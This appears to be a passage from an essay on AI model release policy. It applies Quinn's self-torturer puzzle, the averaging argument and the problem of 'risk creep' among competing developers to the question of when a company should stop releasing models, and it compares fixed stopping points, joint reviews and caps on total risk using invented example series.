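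A misleading score will sometimes trigger a fixed consequence. Mythos Preview beat the language-model mark 13 times over and still could not get through a technical tutorial without factual errors, so a halt tied to that mark would have been a mistake. thezvi thinks companies should honour their thresholds even when a crossing doesn't seem to count, and accept some real sacrifices to do so, but concedes that a company that could never loosen its rules would never adopt strict ones.

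Anthropic could still decide what a CoBench score of 85% will trigger before it knows which model will reach it. One modest option would be an outside review of whether that model can replace research staff. Anthropic would also need to keep the problems fixed, or test older models on each new set, so that readers could tell when scores had fallen only because the problems were harder.

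## Releasing step by step and the puzzle of the self-torturer

A company that has judged a model to be below its threshold still has to decide whether to release it. Suppose each release brings useful products and revenue and adds only a little risk. Every release may look worthwhile by itself, yet the whole series may leave people worse off than if it had never begun. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* covers such problems, in which choices that each seem to serve someone's concerns well serve them badly as a series.

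### Quinn's dial

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagines a man who agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may either leave the dial alone or turn it up one setting and receive $10,000. He may never turn it back. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, but he can between settings that are far enough apart. The highest settings are so painful that he would gladly give up all the money to return to 0.

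His preferences form a cycle. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, because it feels the same and pays him $10,000 more. For the same reason he prefers 2 to 1, 3 to 2, and so on up to 1,000. But he prefers 0 to 1,000. No set of numbers can represent these preferences, because each setting would need a higher value than the one before it, yet setting 1,000 would need a lower value than setting 0. Standard decision theory therefore counts the man as irrational. Quinn thought that each of his preferences was reasonable and that the theory needed revising.

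The puzzle resembles the sorites, but the self-torturer cannot respond to an unclear case just by calling it borderline, because he still has to turn the dial or leave it. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, calls such a case a "practical sorites". A company with a finished model is in the same position, since putting off the decision means not releasing the model for now.

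### A stopping point chosen in advance

Quinn's solution was for the man to choose a stopping point at the start and keep to it. He can find one by comparing widely spaced settings, where the differences are plain. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, describes a man who compares only every fiftieth setting. If he prefers 300, with its money, to every lower setting on the list, but finds 350 worse than one of them, he should plan to stop at 300.

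When the self-torturer reaches setting 300, he will prefer 301. But he could have predicted this when he planned to stop at 300, so he has learned nothing that would justify changing the plan. Quinn held that "a reasonable strategy that correctly anticipated all facts" still binds.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what is wrong with someone who plans to stop at setting 25 but goes on to 26 and stops there, richer and in not noticeably more pain. Michael Bratman had argued that a person who abandons the plan should expect to continue to the last setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person could still stop later. That may be true of a rational person, but outsiders have little reason to trust a new stopping point from a company that is under commercial pressure and has already moved its stopping point once.

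White raises the different objection that a man who never makes a plan and ends up in agony has plainly gone wrong, even though he has broken no plan. White concludes that the man should take a step only if it could have belonged to a plan that was reasonable at the outset, whether or not he made one. By this standard, a developer that never announced a limit is no freer to keep releasing models than one that did.

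### Whether each step is harmless

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, reject Quinn's argument. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's account of their reply, the self-torturer first tries the settings in different orders and describes the pain each time. She might call the pain moderate rather than slight in 3.7% of her descriptions at one setting and in 4% at the next. She can't feel the difference on any one occasion, but the record is evidence that the higher setting hurts slightly more. She should therefore count each turn of the dial as a small expected harm, and at some point the money will no longer make up for it.

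Tests of AI models can reveal small differences in the same way. If one model gave dangerous help in 3.7% of trials and its successor in 4%, a reviewer reading a few transcripts would not notice the difference. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 65,000 trials of each model, which is feasible for a short automated test but not for a laboratory study with human volunteers.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the self-torturer may care only about how she feels now, not about how she would describe the pain on other occasions. This is a reasonable objection about pain, but it doesn't apply to releases. People care whether a catastrophe happens, so a higher chance of one matters even if nobody can perceive the increase.

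In their own solution, Tenenbaum and Raffman keep the assumption that each turn is worth taking when considered alone. They treat "a relatively pain-free life" as a vague project, like writing a good book. An author can read one more newspaper article and still write the book, but not if she always reads one more. To be rational, she must work enough over the whole period, and she may work at a given moment even when reading would be more pleasant. Likewise, the self-torturer must stop at an acceptable point, and she may refuse the money at a particular step even though that step would do no noticeable harm. If she never stops, her choices are irrational as a series, although no single choice is.

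"Developing AI safely" looks like a vague project too. On this account, a critic could fault a company for a whole series of releases without identifying a bad one. That would be useful to outsiders, who often lack the evidence to say which release went too far. But the account does little to help the company decide when to stop. White complains that Tenenbaum and Raffman don't explain when someone with a vague project may turn down a clear benefit for its sake.

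Elson thinks their account is unnecessary because the claim that every turn is worth taking is a false tolerance premise. He starts with an example in which each payment is worth 5 units and the total pain grows by about a third with every turn. The tenth turn adds about 4.4 units of pain and is worth taking, but the eleventh adds about 5.8 and is not. If the man's preferences are vague, the best stopping point is vague too, and he should stop at any setting in the borderline zone. Elson admits that this does not solve the version in which the man truly cannot perceive the steps.

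In Elson's example, the man is worse off than at setting 0 only from setting 16. If he waited to stop until the whole series looked like a mistake, he would have taken several turns too many. A developer could make the same error by defending its latest release on the grounds that AI has done more good than harm so far.

### The averaging argument

If a series of steps is harmful overall, at least one step must be harmful. Suppose N steps together add harm H. If every step added less than H/N, the total would be less than H, so at least one step must add H/N or more.

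The argument can also include benefits. If a series of steps does more harm than good overall, at least one step did more harm than good. The blog post *Irrational Increments for the Self-Torturer* (2016) uses this against Quinn. If 100 equal turns of the dial are not worth 100 equal payments, the average turn is not worth one payment. A few early turns may still be worthwhile, perhaps because money matters more to a poor man, but then some later turns must be worse than average.

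This assumes that each setting has a definite level of badness, so that the harm of a turn is the difference between two levels. A defender of Quinn can reject the assumption, since the puzzle was supposed to show that the man's preferences do not fit on a single scale. This defence is much weaker for catastrophic risk, because the chance of a catastrophe is a number even if nobody knows it, and a series of releases cannot raise it unless at least one of them does.

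The conclusion still holds even though separate chances do not simply add up. For eight releases to carry a combined 8% chance of catastrophe, at least one must carry a chance of 1.04% or more (1 − 0.92^(1/8)), slightly above the 1% you get by dividing 8% by eight.

The table shows three invented series of eight releases. Each figure is the number of percentage points a release adds to the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the benefits of each release are worth 0.6 points of added risk, or 4.8 points for all eight.

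| Release | Even series | Rising series | Series with a jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Best place to stop | Before release 1 | After release 4 | After release 5 |

All three series add 8 points of risk for 4.8 points of benefit, so by the averaging argument each must contain at least one release that was not worth making. A critic who knows only these totals cannot tell which releases were mistakes. In the even series every release was, in the rising series the last four were, and in the series with a jump only release 6 was.

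Suppose also that reviewers can detect only increases of at least 1.5 points. They would object to releases 7 and 8 in the rising series and to release 6 in the series with a jump, but to nothing in the even series, where every release does more harm than good. "We could not detect any added risk" is therefore a much weaker claim than "there was no added risk". Eight increases that each fall just short of detection could add up to almost 12 points.

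The argument also doesn't show that a long series of releases must be harmful. If the total benefit were worth 10 points, all eight releases in the even series would be worth making. The critic needs separate evidence that the total risk outweighs the total benefit, and for AI that is usually the disputed question.

Tenenbaum and Raffman raise a difficult case in which damage does not accumulate. On one hypothesis about smoking, each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of starting a cancer. They think a person can reasonably smoke a few and then quit, whereas standard theory implies that if one cigarette is worth the risk, so is the next, and so on for life. Similarly, twenty releases with independent 0.5% chances of catastrophe would carry a combined risk of about 9.5%. If every release brought the same benefit and the twenty together were not worth that combined risk, no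 single release, including the first, would be worth a 0.5% risk. A company that wants to make "just a few" such releases would have to argue that the early ones bring larger benefits.

### Competitors and risk creep

Quinn's man is the only person who can turn his dial, whereas several AI companies can each add to the total risk, and each can compare its new model with what its rivals already offer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) warns that judging only the risk a model adds to what already exists can lead to "risk creep". Many models may each add too little risk to cross a threshold, while the total grows substantially.

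Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each model adds 0.5 points of risk over the riskiest model already available. After ten releases the risk is 5 points higher, but the companies correctly assessed each increase as 0.5. White describes the same mistake in the self-torturer, who judges each setting only against the "shifting baseline" of the one before.

According to the Forum, several companies used some form of this comparison in June 2025. Meta asked whether a model enabled "net new" outcomes that people could not achieve with existing tools, including other advanced models. Microsoft and Amazon also compared a model with what was already available. Google could adjust its security if a model was not meaningfully different from widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Under this wording, a dangerous model can become part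 of the baseline if nobody has yet demonstrated the danger.

The alternative is a fixed baseline. At that time, Anthropic compared models with the situation in 2023, without counting any safeguards. It could, however, reconsider the safeguards it required if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. The Forum objects that fixed baselines could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker protections. Fixed baselines also ignore changes in the world unrelated to AI. The Forum does not choose between the two approaches.

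Competition also limits what the averaging argument can prove. Suppose two companies are about to release equally dangerous models, and releasing either or both would add 2 points of risk. Each company can truthfully say that its release makes no difference, because the other's would add the 2 points anyway. The two differences sum to zero, yet the risk rises by 2. The averaging argument applies to releases in the order they happen, so the company that goes first adds the full 2 points. But that company can still say that its rival would have done the same a week later.

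Kagan (2011) discusses cases like this, in which a group's acts have bad results although it seems to make no difference whether any one member takes part. Here, the two companies can prevent the harm, but only if both hold back. The excuse also depends on a prediction about the rival that a company has an obvious motive to believe.

### Smooth inputs and sudden capability

The self-torturer knows that the next setting will feel the same as the current one. A developer can't be as sure that the next model will be much like the current one, because an important ability may appear quickly even when training compute, data and test scores rise smoothly.

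A research project might need 100 steps, all of which have to go right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, completes the project 0.6% of the time. At 99% reliability it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. An improvement of less than five percentage points per step turns a model that almost never finishes the project into one that usually does. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so the change may come at a lower per-step reliability or be less steep.

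A small gain on an index can therefore bring a large gain in danger, though companies may be tempted to argue that it can't. Mythos 5.1 scores 1.25 points higher than Opus 5 on Anthropic's capability index, but a reviewer can infer little from that gain alone about how much more of a research project the newer model could finish. A reviewer who measured reliability at each step, and knew how many steps the project had, could predict the rise from 0.6% to 90%. The danger is greatest when nobody knows which abilities are still missing.

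A jump is also easier to detect once it has happened. In the invented series with a jump, reviewers who could not notice a rise smaller than 1.5 points would still catch the 7.3-point rise if they tested for the right danger before release. Ordinary model-by-model review works best in this series and worst in the even one.

### Three remedies

A developer could fix a stopping point in advance, as Quinn advised. It could review several releases together, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. Or it could limit the total change from a fixed starting point, however small each step is. The next table applies one version of each remedy to the invented series and shows how much risk the company would have added by the time it stopped.

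| Remedy | Even series | Rising series | Series with a jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop after release 4 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| After every four releases, stop if they added 1.5 points or more | 4.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Refuse any release that would take the total above 2 points | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |

A stopping point fixed in advance requires no measurement between releases, so a series of small steps cannot shift it, and it has the advantages of any exact line. But the company has to choose it when it knows least. Stopping after release 4 is ideal in the rising series, slightly too early in the series with a jump, and four releases too late in the even series. Quinn's self-torturer can avoid this problem because he may try out different settings at the start of each week before the dial returns to its previous position, whereas a developer cannot test a model it will build in two years.

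Joint review reveals small changes by adding them together. It detects the even series at release 4, where model-by-model review would have found nothing. Its weakness is that it takes place after the models are released. In the other two series, the first four releases add less than 1.5 points, and by the next review the company has already made the worst releases. The company would do better to compare each new model, before release, with the one from four releases earlier. That would stop the rising series after release 4 and the series with a jump after release 5. But this comparison leaves out changes made more than four releases ago, so a series that added 0.3 points each time could continue forever.

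A limit on total change counts the change from every earlier release, which makes it the most direct protection against risk creep. It does best in the table, partly because the table assumes that the company can measure the total accurately before each release. If the company's estimates could be 1.5 points too low, a limit of 2 points might let the real total reach 3.5, so the company would have to set the limit lower to keep the same protection. The limit also has to start from an acceptable level. In the even series, 2 points of added risk was already more than the benefits justified.

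Competition makes a limit on total risk harder to apply. If the limit covers one company's models, ten companies could each stay within it and together add ten times the risk it allows. If it covers the whole industry, a company may rush to release its model before rivals use up what remains. A regulator could prevent this rush by giving each company a share of the limit, but companies acting alone could not.

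The remedies work best together. A developer could limit the total change, test every model for sudden jumps, and use joint reviews to check whether its estimates of the total were right. A stopping point fixed in advance would then be most useful as a fallback if the developer can no longer measure the total with any confidence.

### Learning between releases

A developer may learn a great deal from a release, unlike Quinn's man, who learns nothing important as he turns the dial. Suppose the third release in the rising series reveals a common kind of misuse, and the company finds a safeguard that halves the risk of every later model. Release 5 would then add 0.45 points instead of 0.9, and the company would give up a real benefit by stopping after release 4. Quinn's rule would let the company continue, because it applies only to a person who correctly anticipated the facts when planning.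 White makes a similar exception for changes that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

Another reason to prefer small steps is that people can learn from each one. If a company holds back four models and then releases the fifth, users and defenders face one large change instead of five small ones, and they have had less time to prepare for it.

A developer could abuse the exception, since something new happens between almost any two releases. It can guard against this by announcing in advance what sort of evidence would justify going past its stopping point, such as a safeguard that has survived outside attacks. Evidence that the next model is only slightly riskier than the last would not count, because the developer knew when it made the plan that this would be true at nearly every step. Evidence that the risk is greater than expected should move the stopping point earlier.

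Some differences from Quinn's case favour more caution. The man receives both the money and the pain, so he has every reason to weigh them fairly. A developer receives much of the benefit of a release, while most of the risk falls on other people, so it will tend to stop later than those people would choose. Unlike the man, who can't retreat at all, a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights people have downloaded or undo harm already done.

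Stopping releases may not stop research automation from advancing, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build its successor, and each successor to help build the next. Any of the three remedies would therefore have to cover a model from the day the company starts using it for research, even if it is never released.
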